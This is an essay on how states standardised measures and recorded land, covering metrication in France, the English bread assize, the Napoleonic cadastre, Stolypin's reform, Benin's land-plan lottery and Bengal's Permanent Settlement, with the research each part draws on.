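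Vague measures did not always favour the lord. Scott mentions evidence that French peasants paid less and less in tithes over a long period. But the landlord was usually the stronger party, and the practice lasted wherever people paid rent in grain. In Lower Burma in the 1920s and 1930s, landlords collected their rice in a basket known as "the cartbreaker".

### The French reform

Before the Estates General met in 1789, each order of French society drew up lists of grievances. The commoners consistently asked for equal measures in theirs, though this was not their main complaint. Petitioners from Brittany wanted "one king, one law, one weight, and one measure". The clergy and nobles did not raise the subject, and Scott infers that the existing measures suited them.

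In 1790 the National Assembly decreed a reform of weights and measures and assigned the work to the Academy of Sciences. The historian Ken Alder, who wrote *The Measure of All Things* (2002), argues that the public got a different reform from the one it had asked for. *Metrication in France and Beyond* (Giunta, 2023) summarizes his argument that artisans and merchants mainly wanted uniformity, while the scientists added a standard taken from nature, division by tens, links between the units and new names.

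The metre was meant to be a natural standard, one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. In 1792 the astronomers Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain set out to survey the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona. Alder recounts in Invention & Technology's *The Mis-measure Of All Things* that Méchain found that his readings at Barcelona disagreed and hid the discrepancy until his death. The finished metre was about 0.2 millimetres too short. The error made no difference to anyone buying cloth, because everyone used the same metre. In 1869 a committee of the Academy accepted that the metre was the length of the platinum bar made in 1799, whatever the size of the earth.

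France had its new units by 1795 and officially adopted the system on 10 December 1799, according to National Geographic's *The French Revolution not only toppled a king* (2020). Scientists were already using it by then. Builders had to use metric units in contracts, but they still measured and bought materials in the old units and converted the figures for the paperwork. Officials confiscated shopkeepers' *toise* sticks (a toise was a little under two metres) and gave them metre sticks, but many people marked the old lengths on them. Even the Paris bureau of weights and measures once sent an invoice that gave the weight of a shipment of metric standards in pounds.

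In November 1800 the government ordered the whole country to use metric units from September 1801, but allowed people to call a kilogram a pound and a kilometre a mile. A pound would then have weighed about twice as much as before, and a mile would have been roughly five-eighths as long. Anyone who heard "pound" would have had to ask which one the speaker meant.

In 1812 Napoleon retreated from strict use of the metric system. His decree, which Giunta quotes, began by declaring that the legal units would not change, although Alder describes it as a return to the units of the old regime. The decree then allowed the multiples and fractions that people found convenient. Shops could sell by *mesures usuelles*, or customary measures, which had the old Paris names and divisions but took their sizes from the metric system. The new pound was half a kilogram, about 2 per cent heavier than the old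 Paris pound.

Historians have usually treated these measures as a setback. *Metrication and Mesures Usuelles*, a talk at a history of science conference in July 2026, argues that they helped the metric system succeed, because people got used to metric quantities without having to learn new words or divide by ten. The summary of the talk gives no figures on what shopkeepers did, but the argument is compatible with evidence that seems to count against it. In 1828 ordinary people still spoke in old units, and the writer Chateaubriand joked that anyone who talked of hectares and metres was sure to be a prefect. But the joke is about vocabulary, and a customer who asked for a pound of butter that year may well have taken home 500 grams.

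In 1816 the restored monarchy abolished the metric system for everyday business. A law of July 1837 brought it back and made the decimal metric system the only legal one from 1 January 1840, tolerating the non-decimal divisions until then. Alder thinks France had fully converted only by the end of the First World War, more than a century after the first adoption, and he attributes much of the change to schools, railways and the growth of cities.

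Other countries also kept old words for new amounts. In the 1810s, Portugal adopted a unit a tenth of a metre long and gave it a traditional Portuguese name. The Finnish *peninkulma* was the distance at which one could hear a dog bark, about six kilometres. When Finland went metric in the 1880s, it redefined the unit as ten kilometres, as the newsletter writer jonn recounts in *This week’s dip into the archives…*. The *peninkulma* then no longer matched the distance at which a bark could be heard.

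### Whether bargaining moved to the price

Kula's account implies that standard units changed how people bargained. If custom fixed the number of bushels or the price of a loaf, people who wanted a better deal had to change the size of the bushel or the loaf. Once the size was fixed too, they would have to bargain openly over the number or the price. For example, if a lord is owed 10 bushels of rent and wants 28 per cent more grain, but must accept level bushels of a legal size, he has to ask for 12.8 bushels.

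Kula found that when flour became more expensive, bakers who feared that raising the price of bread would cause a riot made the loaf smaller instead. English law required bakers to do this. The Assize of Bread fixed the price of each kind of loaf and reduced its weight as the price of grain rose, as Ross explains in *The Assize of Bread*. If we leave aside the baker's costs and profit, a 50% rise in the price of wheat cut a penny loaf to two-thirds of its previous weight. The system lasted from at least 1266 until 1836, according to Cherfas in *Wheats and Measures*.

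Under the Assize, the size of the loaf changed while the ounce stayed the same. Without a dependable ounce, nobody could have checked whether the baker had shrunk the loaf by the right amount. So a standard unit did not force bargaining to shift to the price.

Coins seem to have mattered more. The blogger jefftk, in *English Bread Regulations*, points out that some English tables fixed the weight of large loaves and let the price vary. In one table, a quartern loaf of about 4 pounds 5 ounces cost just over 16 farthings. The farthing was the smallest coin, so the smallest possible price rise was about 6 per cent. On a penny loaf, which cost four farthings, it would have been 25 per cent, so it was easier to change the weight. The Charleston County Public Library's *Charleston’s Daily Bread* also cites inflexible coinage as a reason that city held the price of bread steady and changed the size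 of the loaf. England, at least for large loaves, switched from adjusting size to adjusting price without adopting the metric system.

Kula is right that goods changed in size when people would not accept a change in price. Standard units let customers measure these changes, and when loaves shrank in France, townspeople and officials insisted on weighing them.

### Whether standard measures exposed the lords

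People changed their houses to suit the window tax, and the result concealed how much they had given up. A standard bushel should have the opposite effect. Once every bushel is the same size and filled level, a higher rent must appear in the rent roll as a higher number. Changing practice to suit the measure would then expose an abuse, as the commoners of 1789 evidently expected.

France never really tested whether standard measures would stop lords from inflating feudal rents, because those rents were gone before the metre arrived. The revolutionaries began abolishing feudal dues in August 1789 and ended the last of them without compensation in July 1793, before the metric law of 1795. The abuse had come to light through the tenants' own complaints, 115 years after the bushel that Kula describes began to grow. The tenants had known about it all along but had taken that long to get a hearing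 in Paris.

In Britain, a standard unit did not make measuring practices uniform. Parliament defined a single Imperial bushel in 1824 but did not ban heaping, or filling a measure above its rim, until the mid-1830s. Velkar reports that in 1834 almost three-fifths of British market towns still sold wheat by volume, while most of the rest used a combination of volume and weight. He concludes that markets needed agreed ways of measuring as well as agreed units.

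Ordinary people did not always want the official measure either. In *Popular Protest and the Persistence of Customary Corn Measures*, Sheldon, Randall and colleagues describe resistance in the west of England to the Winchester bushel, the legal standard before 1824. A poor buyer might object because, if the local bushel was larger and a dealer switched to the Winchester one without lowering the price, the buyer got less grain for his money. Such a dealer was using the same trick as the lord, but with an honest measure and the support of the law.

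Uniform measures protect the weaker party once he knows what he owes or pays in the new units, but they can hurt him during the changeover. On balance, the petitioners of 1789 were probably right to want them. A farmer could learn useful things about his land from the old units, but he could keep that knowledge after the law changed, and French people went on thinking in the old units for decades.

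The government gained more. *Metric reform as a workshop of scientific and economic governance*, a Cambridge dissertation, finds that by the end of the 1790s the French state was giving up its ambition to manage production while strengthening its power to monitor output. Thomas Jefferson, who had failed to bring the metric system to the United States, later asked John Quincy Adams: "Shall we mould our citizens to the law, or the law to our citizens?" France eventually moulded its citizens to the law, but this took until about 1918.

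The official record no longer showed the labour and fertility that the journal and the rasière had captured. Alder argues that the reformers meant price to express such differences instead. Price could do this for land that people regularly sold or leased, since a buyer will pay less for a hectare of rock. But a family might hold the same fields for generations without putting a price on them, and a tax office that knew only the fields' area still had to send someone to look at the soil.

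## Cadastral maps and the fields redrawn to suit them

Napoleon's finance law of September 1807 ordered surveyors to measure every parcel of land in France and experts to value it, so that each owner would pay tax in proportion to the income from his land. The revolutionaries had promised such a tax in 1790 but had no reliable figures for what land was worth. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, cites an official report of 1817 showing that the tax took an average of 16.6 per cent of land income in the department of Cantal and 10 per cent in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within each department, some owners paid as little as 2.4 per cent and others 50 per cent.

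### How the Napoleonic survey worked

An earlier method was meant to save labour. In 1802 the government ordered maps of 1,800 communes chosen by lot. Surveyors drew one outline around all the adjoining land under the same crop, however many people owned it. They added up the areas that the owners declared, compared the total with the area on the map and worked out a correction for communes that had no map. For example, if owners declared 80 hectares of a vineyard that measured 100, the correction was 1.25. Officials gave up the method because it raised an honest owner's bill by the same proportion as a cheat's, and without a map of the parcels they couldn't tell the two apart.

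The survey of 1807 recorded land parcel by parcel. The official manual of 1811 defined a parcel as a piece of land in one locality with one kind of cultivation and one owner. *L'établissement du cadastre en Indre-et-Loire* (2007), by the Archives départementales d'Indre-et-Loire, describes how the work went in that part of the Loire valley.

The surveyor first walked the commune's boundary with the mayor, a resident who knew the ground, and their counterparts from the neighbouring commune. At Artannes in April 1819, the mayor of neighbouring Pont-de-Ruan wanted to move the boundary from some ditches to the roads, which he thought more permanent. The mayor of Artannes objected that his commune would lose six houses. The surveyor admitted that roads suited the ministry's instructions better, but he recommended keeping the old boundary, and the prefect agreed four years later.

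Next came triangulation. The surveyor measured one long baseline on the ground and then only angles, sighting on steeples, poplars and pear trees. If a is the measured side of a triangle, A the angle opposite it and B another of the angles, the side opposite B is

b = a × sin B / sin A.

That side then served as the base of the next triangle, until a net of triangles covered the commune. Within the net the surveyor measured each parcel in its owner's presence and gave it a number. If two people claimed a parcel, he drew its outline in dots. A chief surveyor checked the finished plan on the ground.

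Two registers accompanied the map. One listed the parcels by number and gave each one's owner, land use, area, quality class and estimated income. The other listed owners alphabetically by family name, with all their parcels in the commune, so the tax office could calculate each owner's bill. An owner with two hectares in a class valued at 40 francs per hectare and one hectare in a class valued at 15 francs would have a taxable income of 95 francs.

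Grading the soil was less reliable than measuring the land. When experts valued land in 13 communes of Indre-et-Loire for the earlier survey, they put an *arpent* (an old unit of area) of ploughland at 8 francs in one commune and 25 in another, and officials sent them back to check. The soil may really have differed that much, but a second valuation might not settle the question the way remeasuring could settle a field's area, because experts could honestly disagree about its income.

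Surveyors had covered a third of the country by 1814. In 1821 a new law made the departments and communes responsible for the work and its cost, and landowners gained more say in it. The survey ended in the mid-1840s according to Degrave, or in 1850 according to the archives. By then the maps showed roughly a hundred million parcels. Clerks entered sales and inheritances in the registers, but the maps stayed as the surveyors had drawn them. From 1850 a commune could have its map revised if it paid. The state offered to share the cost in 1898 but didn't order a general renewal until 1930, so a commune mapped early might have used the same map for more than a century.

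Degrave used the survey dates of 2,697 cantons, the districts into which France groups its communes, to test whether the cadastre made the state better at taxing land. As the survey advanced through a department, the land tax collected there stayed the same or fell slightly, and collectors used force as often as before. Degrave attributes this to landowners narrowing the project and to governments never using the results to redistribute the tax burden. The revenue figures alone don't prove that the survey failed, since a survey meant to make a tax fairer need not raise more money. But cantons surveyed before 1821, under central control, collected more tax per head in 1881 than close neighbours surveyed later, which suggests that who controlled the surveyors mattered. Degrave also finds suggestive evidence that communal land passed into private hands after an area was mapped.

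### Land that would not fit on the map

A cadastral map shows only the edges of parcels. Officials added the soil class and the main crop, but Scott notes that they usually ignored what else a field produced. A wheat field might also supply bedding straw, gleanings, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms, often gathered by people who did not own it. The registers also used average yields, although harvests vary from year to year, and Scott traces many rural tax revolts to taxes that stayed fixed in bad years.

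Some land had no single owner for a cadastral map to record. In Danish villages of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, households belonged to an *ejerlav*, a community whose members had rights to use its ploughland, waste and forest. A surveyor could have drawn the village boundary but not matched each household to a holding inside it.

On a large Norwegian farm, or *gard*, each household owned a share of the farm's value, called *skyld*, rather than particular fields. One household might own half and two others a quarter each. A tax office could have billed them in those proportions without a map, so the shares were a bigger problem for the surveyor than for the tax collector. The collector had trouble with what the households earned in other ways. They also fished, hunted, collected resin and burned charcoal on common land, which people from nearby villages used as well, although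 the law forbade it.

Scott thinks officials were right that common land yielded less tax. He is unconvinced by the evidence for their other claim, that it yielded less produce.

### Lalouette's plan to write down custom

France briefly considered basing its rural law on local customs. A rural code drafted between 1803 and 1807 would instead have abolished most customary rights, including common pasture and free passage over other people's land. Many revolutionaries blocked it because they feared that large landowners would use it to rebuild feudal power. Napoleon ordered a new study, and at about the same time Lalouette, a deputy, proposed to collect local practices from all over France, classify them and make them law by decree.

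Scott gives two reasons why Lalouette's plan failed. First, officials who wanted one property law for the whole country saw it as a mortal threat. Second, local practices varied from farm to farm and year to year, so whoever wrote them down would have to choose among them. Local notables could probably get their own version chosen, and poorer people would then lose rights they depended on. The code never passed, partly because it seemed to favour landowners.

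Nobody tried the plan, so its defeat doesn't show that it would have failed in practice. The worry about choosing what to record is harder to dismiss, because a clerk can take away a right if his form has no line for it. Scott imagines a village based on practices in Southeast Asia. When a storm fells a tree there, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. A register with one line for the tree's owner would record the family's right to the trunk but omit the other villagers' rights to the rest.

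### The Stolypin reform

Russia set out to change the fields instead. In November 1906, Prime Minister Pyotr Stolypin's government allowed peasants to take their land out of the village commune, which had controlled most of the ploughland since the end of serfdom in 1861. Unlike the Dawes Act, the reform left it to each household to start the process.

In Novoselok and Khotynitsa, two villages Scott uses as examples, a household might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips so that it had some land of every kind. In most of Russia the commune could also redistribute strips as families grew or shrank. Villagers did this by moving small stakes along one side of a field, and divided irregular fields by expected yield instead of area.

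Scattered strips spread risk. Suppose that yields on every strip vary from year to year by the same standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two strips is ρ. The average yield of a household with n strips then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ten strips and a correlation of 0.5 between their harvests, the household's harvest varies about 74 per cent as much as it would on a single strip. If bad weather hits every strip equally, the correlation is 1 and scattering doesn't help. Castañeda Dower and Markevich (2017), in *The Stolypin Reform and Agricultural Productivity in Late Imperial Russia*, note that droughts, the main danger, usually affected all of European Russia at once. The strips were probably better insurance against a flooded hollow or a local hailstorm than against drought.

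They also had drawbacks. Some strips were only half a metre wide, too narrow for machines. By one estimate, a peasant spent as long walking to a strip more than six kilometres away as he spent working on it. Because neighbours' strips lay on either side and the village grazed its animals over the whole field after the harvest, everyone had to sow and reap the same crops at the same time.

Under the reform, a household could take personal title to the strips it was farming or exchange them for one consolidated block. A commune could vote to consolidate by a two-thirds majority, and a single household could demand a block even if its neighbours objected. In Novoselok, surveyors laid out 17 *khutor*, blocks with a farmhouse on each, and tried to give every one some meadow, ploughland and forest. Khotynitsa got 10 *khutor* and 78 *otrub*, blocks whose owners still lived in the village.

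The two villages were unusually tidy. Of 12.3 million peasant households in European Russia, about 2 million took title. More than 6 million applied for consolidation, but only 1.2 million managed it. The country had only 600 land surveyors in 1906 and 3,300 in 1914, and one consolidation could take two years. Some communes illegally barred consolidators from the common pasture and woods, or let cattle loose on their new fields. Only a quarter of households leaving the commune agreed terms with it, and about 250,000 withdrew their applications.

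Scott doesn't say how many peasants consolidated only on paper and kept their old strips. His best evidence that the countryside remained illegible comes from the First World War, when officials did not know how much grain or how many animals they could reasonably take, so they ruined some farmers and let others hoard. But nine in ten households had never consolidated, so officials would have been ignorant about most farms even if every registered consolidation had been genuine.

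A truthful entry could also mislead. A household that took title but kept its strips did own them, and the register correctly listed it as independent of the commune. But its land still lay among the commune's strips, so it had to keep following the commune's rotation.

### Whether consolidation raised harvests

Castañeda Dower and Markevich compared changes in grain yields across 45 provinces between 1905 and 1914. Better farmers might have been more eager to consolidate their land, so the researchers used the share of applications that officials completed, which depended heavily on the supply of surveyors and on red tape. This works only if harvests in provinces with slow officials did not differ for some other reason.

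Consolidation raised yields, and most of the gain came where whole villages consolidated together. Gaining title without consolidating lowered yields in the short run. Consolidation probably helped because farmers no longer had to agree with their neighbours on what to plant. *The Stolypin reform and agricultural productivity in late imperial Russia* (Castañeda Dower and Markevich 2019), the published version, adds that farmers could now adopt improvements that were already available. The loss is harder to explain, but applying for title took time and money, and some people may have wanted it only to sell the land or leave it idle.

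The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The working paper's projection that full consolidation would have doubled grain production extrapolates from a tenth of households to all of them. In its simplest estimate, yields rise by 3.4 per cent for every 1 per cent of households that take title and consolidate, so 10 per cent of households would raise yields by 34 per cent. Actual yields rose by roughly 36 per cent, from about 700 kilograms a hectare in 1905 to almost 950 in 1913, so the reform would account for nearly all the growth. But Kopsidis and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that between 1892 and 1913 yields on peasant allotments grew much like those on private land, which the reform did not touch. If the reform had had such a large effect, yields on peasant land should have grown faster.

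Machinery production is also a poor guide to the effects of consolidation. *Liberal Reform in an Illiberal Regime*, a more favourable account of the reform, reports that Russian production of farm machines rose from 13.3 million roubles in 1900 to 60.5 million in 1913. But production had already reached 38.3 million in 1908, when few households had consolidated.

Castañeda Dower, Markevich and Eugenia Chernina found in 2014 that the reform also increased migration within the empire. Before 1906 a peasant who left a commune that redistributed its land usually got nothing for his strips. With a title he could sell them to another peasant and use the money to start elsewhere. Yields per hectare do not measure what these migrants gained. If a family sold its strips and did well in Siberia, the harvest figures for its old province might reflect only the loss of its labor.

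### A lottery for land surveys in Benin

A century after Stolypin, the West African state of Benin tried something close to Lalouette's idea. Its Rural Landholding Plans (*Plans Fonciers Ruraux*) recorded the rights that villagers already had under custom and left the fields where they were. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a United States aid agency, put about $34 million into the country's land reforms. In each village, investigators listed everyone's claims. Surveyors then mapped the parcels and set cornerstones at their edges, while neighbours settled disputes on the spot. A local commission helped record each parcel's owners and users in the terms those people used themselves, and certificates were to follow.

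More villages qualified than the programme could take, so officials held 80 public lotteries and drew 300 villages out of 576. No large land programme had chosen villages this way before. Because the choice in Benin was random, the selected villages should not have differed systematically from the rest beforehand, as places surveyed early in France and Russia may have.

*Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa* (Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 3,507 households in 291 of these villages in March and April 2011. The main analysis covers 2,972 households and 6,094 parcels. Surveyors had finished in the winning villages an average of eleven months earlier, and people there were still waiting for certificates.

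| Share of parcels | Villages that lost the lottery | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked with cornerstones | 6% | +25 points |
| Newly planted with trees in the past year | 4.0% | +1.7 points |
| Growing perennial cash crops, such as oil palm | 6.7% | +2.6 points |
| Rented out | 6.5% | −1.6 points |

The increases in planting are small in percentage points, but each is a relative increase of about 40 per cent. *Formalization without certification?*, the version published in 2018, puts the shift towards long-term investment at 23 to 43 per cent. The fall in renting out is less certain statistically. Harvests did not improve, which is unsurprising because the new trees had been in the ground for a year or less.

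Goldstein and colleagues explain the planting with a simple model. A farmer divides his labour between a seasonal crop and a slower one, such as oil palm. Somebody has more time to seize the slower crop before it earns anything, so safer ownership raises its expected return more, and the farmer shifts labour towards it.

Tree planting is an imperfect measure of confidence in Benin, however, because people also plant trees to mark a border or stake a claim. In the winning villages, cornerstones now marked some borders, and people were less likely to describe a parcel as bounded by trees. That makes it more likely that the new trees were investments, but some owners may have planted them to strengthen a claim before the certificates came. Survey answers do not settle the question, because households in winning villages were as likely as others to say they feared losing land left fallow, and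 they reported about as many land conflicts.

Women's farming gives better evidence that the stones offered some protection. Households headed by women left more land fallow in the winning villages, even though others may treat fallow land as vacant and take it. Women also moved work from the newly marked parcels to unmarked land outside the village, where their presence helped guard their claim.

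### Widows who stayed

In much of rural Benin a woman moves to her husband's village and farms his family's land, so she can lose both her home and her fields if he dies. By custom she has some protection if a son lives with her or if she marries her husband's brother. A 2004 law forbids such marriages. Researchers held group discussions in 71 villages in 2021. The women's groups in 79 per cent of the villages said that these marriages still took place, and those in only 6 per cent knew about the law.

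*Certified to Stay?* (Botea, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2015 follow-up of the households first surveyed in 2011. Among 310 households headed by widows in 2011, 80.5 per cent of those in the losing villages were still there, and the figure was about 12 points higher in the winning villages. Nearly all of the difference came from widows with no son at home, who were 21 points more likely to have stayed if their village had won. The programme made no detectable difference for widows who lived with a son. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Right to stay?*.

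The estimate is 12 points, but with only 310 households, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 24. The first interviews also took place after the surveyors had finished, so the programme could already have influenced which widows headed households. Still, the effect was concentrated among widows without sons, as one would expect if the programme substituted for a protection that other widows already had.

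The programme can't have helped widows mainly through certificates. By 2015 officials had delivered only 19 per cent of the certificates they expected to issue, partly because of the fees and the distance to town halls. The programme had also created village land committees. Villages that won the programme's lottery were 44.5 percentage points more likely to have a woman on the body that dealt with land, from a base of 8 per cent. Workshops also stressed women's rights. Because the winning villages got the maps, committees and workshops together, nobody can tell from the lottery whether maps alone would have helped widows.

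Staying put did not necessarily mean prospering, either. Botea and colleagues found no evidence that women received a larger share of farm income. Fewer wives in the winning villages said they expected to inherit nothing, but mostly because more of them answered "don't know".

### Rights that the surveys could miss

The Benin programme was supposed to record secondary rights too, such as a tenant's right to farm a field or a wife's right to use her husband's land, but Goldstein and colleagues report that it concentrated on owners. They suggest that some owners took back rented parcels to secure their claims before the certificates arrived, which would explain why renting out land became less common.

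If so, the programme made owners more secure but caused tenants to lose land. This is doubtful, though, because the share of parcels that households in the same survey said they rented in hardly changed. Male heads of household in winning villages were 12 points more likely to say the programme improved security for women and 6 points more likely to say it did so for landowners, with no clear change for tenants or migrants. The evidence that widows gained is stronger than the evidence that tenants lost, but the survey was much better at finding widows.

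The land register could show neither change. It can list a widow's parcel even if her in-laws have driven her out, and it does not record the loss of a right that nobody entered. A household survey can detect both changes if it reaches the people concerned. The main analysis of 2011 left out households with no parcel in their own village, about 15 per cent of those interviewed, and a sample of resident households would miss herders who came through with their animals for part of the year. To find out what such people lost, someone would have had to ask who grazed, gleaned and gathered on each piece of land, both before the cornerstones went in and afterwards.

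The figures that Degrave and the Stolypin economists used for France and Russia include no such record. Degrave can show that communal land became private, but not whose cows had grazed on it. In Benin, 231 of the 3,507 households had moved out of their villages by 2015, and the researchers managed to find and interview 32 of them.

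## Fixed land tenure in Bengal after 1793

In 1793 the British rulers of Bengal declared who owned the province's farmland without sending anyone to measure the fields. Under this Permanent Settlement, the man who collected land tax from an estate became its owner, and the tax he owed the government was fixed permanently. The register needed little more than a name and a sum of money for each estate. Officials in Calcutta could read it easily, but they could learn almost nothing from it about the people who grew the crops.

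### Three claims on one field

Before British rule, a field in Bengal usually had no single owner. By custom, the cultivator, or *raiyat*, could keep farming it as long as he paid the usual dues. The ruler claimed part of the harvest as revenue. A *zamindar* held the right to collect this revenue from a territory, which might be one village or a whole district. He owed the ruler an agreed sum and kept whatever he collected above it.

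Zamindars were a mixed group. *Land, State Capacity and Colonialism* (Lee 2017) lists descendants of petty rulers, soldiers rewarded by a king, and bankers who had bought zamindari rights as an investment. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer 2005) traces others to Mughal officials who made their posts hereditary when the empire weakened in the early eighteenth century. Zamindars also kept their own police and courts.

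The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, won the right to Bengal's revenue in 1765. By 1793 land revenue had almost doubled, according to a history cited in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India* (Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, 2012). The Company wanted a steady income and someone responsible for paying it, and the zamindars already collected the revenue. Banerjee and Iyer add that officials mistook them for large farmers, whereas historians see them as local chieftains. Tradition could be used to justify different systems. In a later dispute over Madras, supporters of landlords and supporters of cultivators both claimed that their own system had prevailed there since ancient times.

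### The bargain and its first casualties

The governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, made each zamindar the owner of his estate, free to sell it or leave it to his heirs, and promised never to raise the revenue. In return the zamindar had to pay on time, or the government could auction the estate. People called this the sunset law, because the money was due by sunset on a fixed day.

Cornwallis hoped that owners would improve their land, since they would keep all the gains. If an estate yields rents of R a year and owes revenue of F, the owner's income is

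R − F.

Because the tax was fixed, the landowner kept every extra rupee of rent. But officials aimed to take about ten-elevenths of the rents at the start, which left him very little margin for a bad year. An estate with rents of 110 rupees would owe 100 and leave its owner 10. If a poor harvest cut his collections by 15 per cent, he would receive 93.5 rupees and have to find another 6.5 or risk losing the estate. If rents later doubled to 220, his income would rise from 10 to 120.

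Lee reports that many local zamindars lost their estates because the initial revenue demand was high, and that outsiders from the towns bought the estates as investments. Later, rents and prices rose while the revenue due stayed fixed, and the owners who had kept their estates grew rich. The government treated punctual payment as a sign that the countryside was well run. But when an estate was auctioned, the owner's name in the register changed and the sum due stayed the same, so the accounts could look healthy whatever was happening in the villages.

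Landlords who had to pay the government by a fixed date pressed their tenants for rent. A regulation of 1799 let them seize a tenant's crops and goods for unpaid rent without first going to court. Banerjee and Iyer cite this regulation and another from 1812 as leaving landlords more or less free to set their own terms.

Some owners leased out their land on terms like those the government had set for them. The raja of Burdwan, one of the largest zamindars, let parts of his estate permanently at fixed rents, and a leaseholder who paid late could lose his lease at auction. The government recognized these leases, called *patni*, in 1819. A leaseholder could grant a similar lease to someone below him. Suppose a zamindar who owed the government 100 rupees leased his villages for 130, and the leaseholder let them again for 160. The second leaseholder would have to collect more than 160 from the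 cultivators to make a profit, but the government's register would still show one owner and 100 rupees.

### What cultivators lost

The code of 1793 required zamindars to give every cultivator a written lease stating his rent. Few did, and the government had no list of cultivators to check against. Cornwallis had also taken away the zamindars' courts and police powers. But Lee notes that the judges of the new local courts had to be landowners and served without pay, and that zamindars still appointed and paid the village watchmen. A cultivator who thought his landlord had broken with custom therefore had to complain to another landlord.

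J. B. Fuller, a later revenue official quoted by Iversen and colleagues, wrote that the settlement left cultivators "mere tenants at will", whom a landlord could remove whenever he liked. Historians disagree about how sharp the break was. Banerjee and Iyer quote Tapan Raychaudhuri, who saw clear continuity in the zamindars' rights and obligations before and after 1793. Lee thinks the zamindars' new legal rights over tenants went far beyond any they had held before. These views can be reconciled, because a family might collect from the same villages as before but only now have a court that would treat it as the owner.

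Cornwallis had reserved the government's power to pass laws protecting cultivators. The government made little serious use of that power until the Rent Act of 1859, which gave a cultivator who had held the same land for twelve years the right to stay on it. His landlord could then raise the rent only on certain grounds.

Cultivators had to prove that they had held their land for twelve years, but the village accountant who could have confirmed it usually worked for the zamindar. A landlord could also move a tenant to a different plot before the twelve years were up. The Bengal Tenancy Act of 1885 prevented this evasion by counting time on any land in the same village toward the twelve years. It also limited how much and how often rents could rise, and provided for surveys that would record each field and the rights of its tenant.

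Iversen and colleagues call the protection from eviction under these acts putative. The 1885 act also did much less for sharecroppers and for people who rented from a protected tenant. But the change was valuable to a farmer with secure occupancy, and the surveys gave him evidence outside his landlord's control.

### Why the government stopped looking

A government that plans to raise the land tax needs to know how much the land can yield. Bengal's government had promised never to raise it, so it made little effort to find out.

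In most of Bombay and Madras, the British collected revenue from individual cultivators and reassessed it periodically. Every village or small group of villages had a resident accountant, who had to record the crops in each field, along with mortgages and changes of ownership. Touring officials checked his books against the fields and what villagers told them. Bengal had village accountants too, but according to Lee they worked for the zamindars and recorded what people owed to the zamindar. In the mid-nineteenth century, government surveyors mapped the boundaries of Bengal's villages but not the fields inside them.

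| Province | Land revenue | Government records of fields | Share of male workers in public administration, 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | Mostly fixed in 1793 | Begun after 1885, never kept current | 0.33% |
| United Provinces | Mostly reassessed, usually every 30 years | From the 1830s in the west and the 1870s in the east | 0.51% |
| Madras | Mostly reassessed | Kept by village accountants | 0.93% |
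| Bombay | Reassessed | Kept by village accountants | 1.85% |

The United Provinces, roughly today's Uttar Pradesh, are the most useful comparison because they also had many large landlords. Few of those landlords had a permanent tax bill, so a settlement officer set a new one every few decades. To do that he needed a detailed survey, which also recorded the tenants' rights. These surveys suggest that landlords alone did not keep the government out of Bengal's villages. Landlords did make some difference, since officials were sparser in the United Provinces than in Bombay or Madras.

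Lee also compared districts statistically, using the 1931 census. After he allowed for soil, rainfall, altitude and the date of British conquest, village officials' share of the workforce was about 70 per cent smaller in a wholly permanently settled district than in one with no permanently settled land. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90 per cent. His comparison group mixes districts of cultivators with districts of temporarily settled landlords, so this estimate separates the effect of the fixed payment from that of landlordism less cleanly than the history of the United Provinces does.

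Survey parties reached the fields of Bengal about a century after the settlement. Their maps and lists soon went out of date because the province still had no village accountants to update them.

### Guessing the harvest before the famine of 1943

A famine in Bengal in 1943 and 1944 killed at least 1.5 million people, and probably many more. The government had poor information about how much rice the province had grown. Fandom's *Bengal famine of 1943*, a wiki article and a weak source on its own, describes how a revenue officer in 1942 would guess the area planted and the likely yield for a tract of 750,000 acres. Senior officials then altered about half of these estimates, commonly by 30 to 40 per cent. The article attributes the especially bad figures to Bengal's land tax system, which fits Lee's findings on the missing village records.

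The official Famine Inquiry Commission, which reported in 1945, recognized that the crop statistics were unreliable. According to *Revisiting the Bengal Famine of 1943-44*, it still repeated the authorities' view that merchants, producers and consumers had hoarded grain, and it accused local politicians and bureaucrats of incompetence. Without a reliable estimate of the harvest, it is hard to tell hoarding from shortage. An official who overestimated the harvest would take empty markets as evidence of hoarding.

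Historians still dispute whether the main cause of the Bengal famine of 1943 was a lack of food or a wartime failure of the market, and poor production statistics make the question hard to settle. The website *Key documents on the Bengal Famine* reports that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who produced a much-discussed table on the subject, also showed how bad these statistics were and suspected political pressure to alter them. After the famine, he took charge of preparing proper ones, which the government had not needed for land revenue since it fixed the amount due in 1793.

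The fixed revenue explains only part of this. Crop statistics were questionable all over India because even when a village accountant could record which crop stood in a field, somebody still had to estimate its yield. The commission also found that official figures understated deaths, but in rural Bengal a village functionary collected reports of deaths from relatives, just as others did elsewhere in India. Better forecasts would have saved lives only if the wartime government had acted on them.

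### Whether landlord districts fell behind

Banerjee and Iyer asked whether the old revenue systems still affected farming after India became independent in 1947. They gave each of 166 districts a number N between 0 and 1, the share of its land that had been outside landlord control in the 1870s or 1880s. They then estimated

y = α + βN + γX + ε

for each district and year, mostly between 1956 and 1987. Here y is an outcome such as the wheat yield, α varies by year, X covers geography and the date of British conquest, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The number of interest is β, the gap between a district with no landlords and one with nothing else.

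In areas without landlords, overall crop yields were 16 per cent higher than in areas with them, wheat yields were 23 per cent higher and fertilizer use was 43 per cent higher. The share of villages with a primary school was 15 percentage points higher, and infant mortality was 40 per cent lower.

British officials might have chosen landlords for districts that were already different. Banerjee and Iyer therefore compared 35 neighbouring districts with different systems, and overall yields were still 15 per cent higher where there had been no landlords. They also used the date of conquest. Areas the British took over between 1820 and 1856 mostly were not given landlords, because official opinion had turned against them, and these areas later did better as well.

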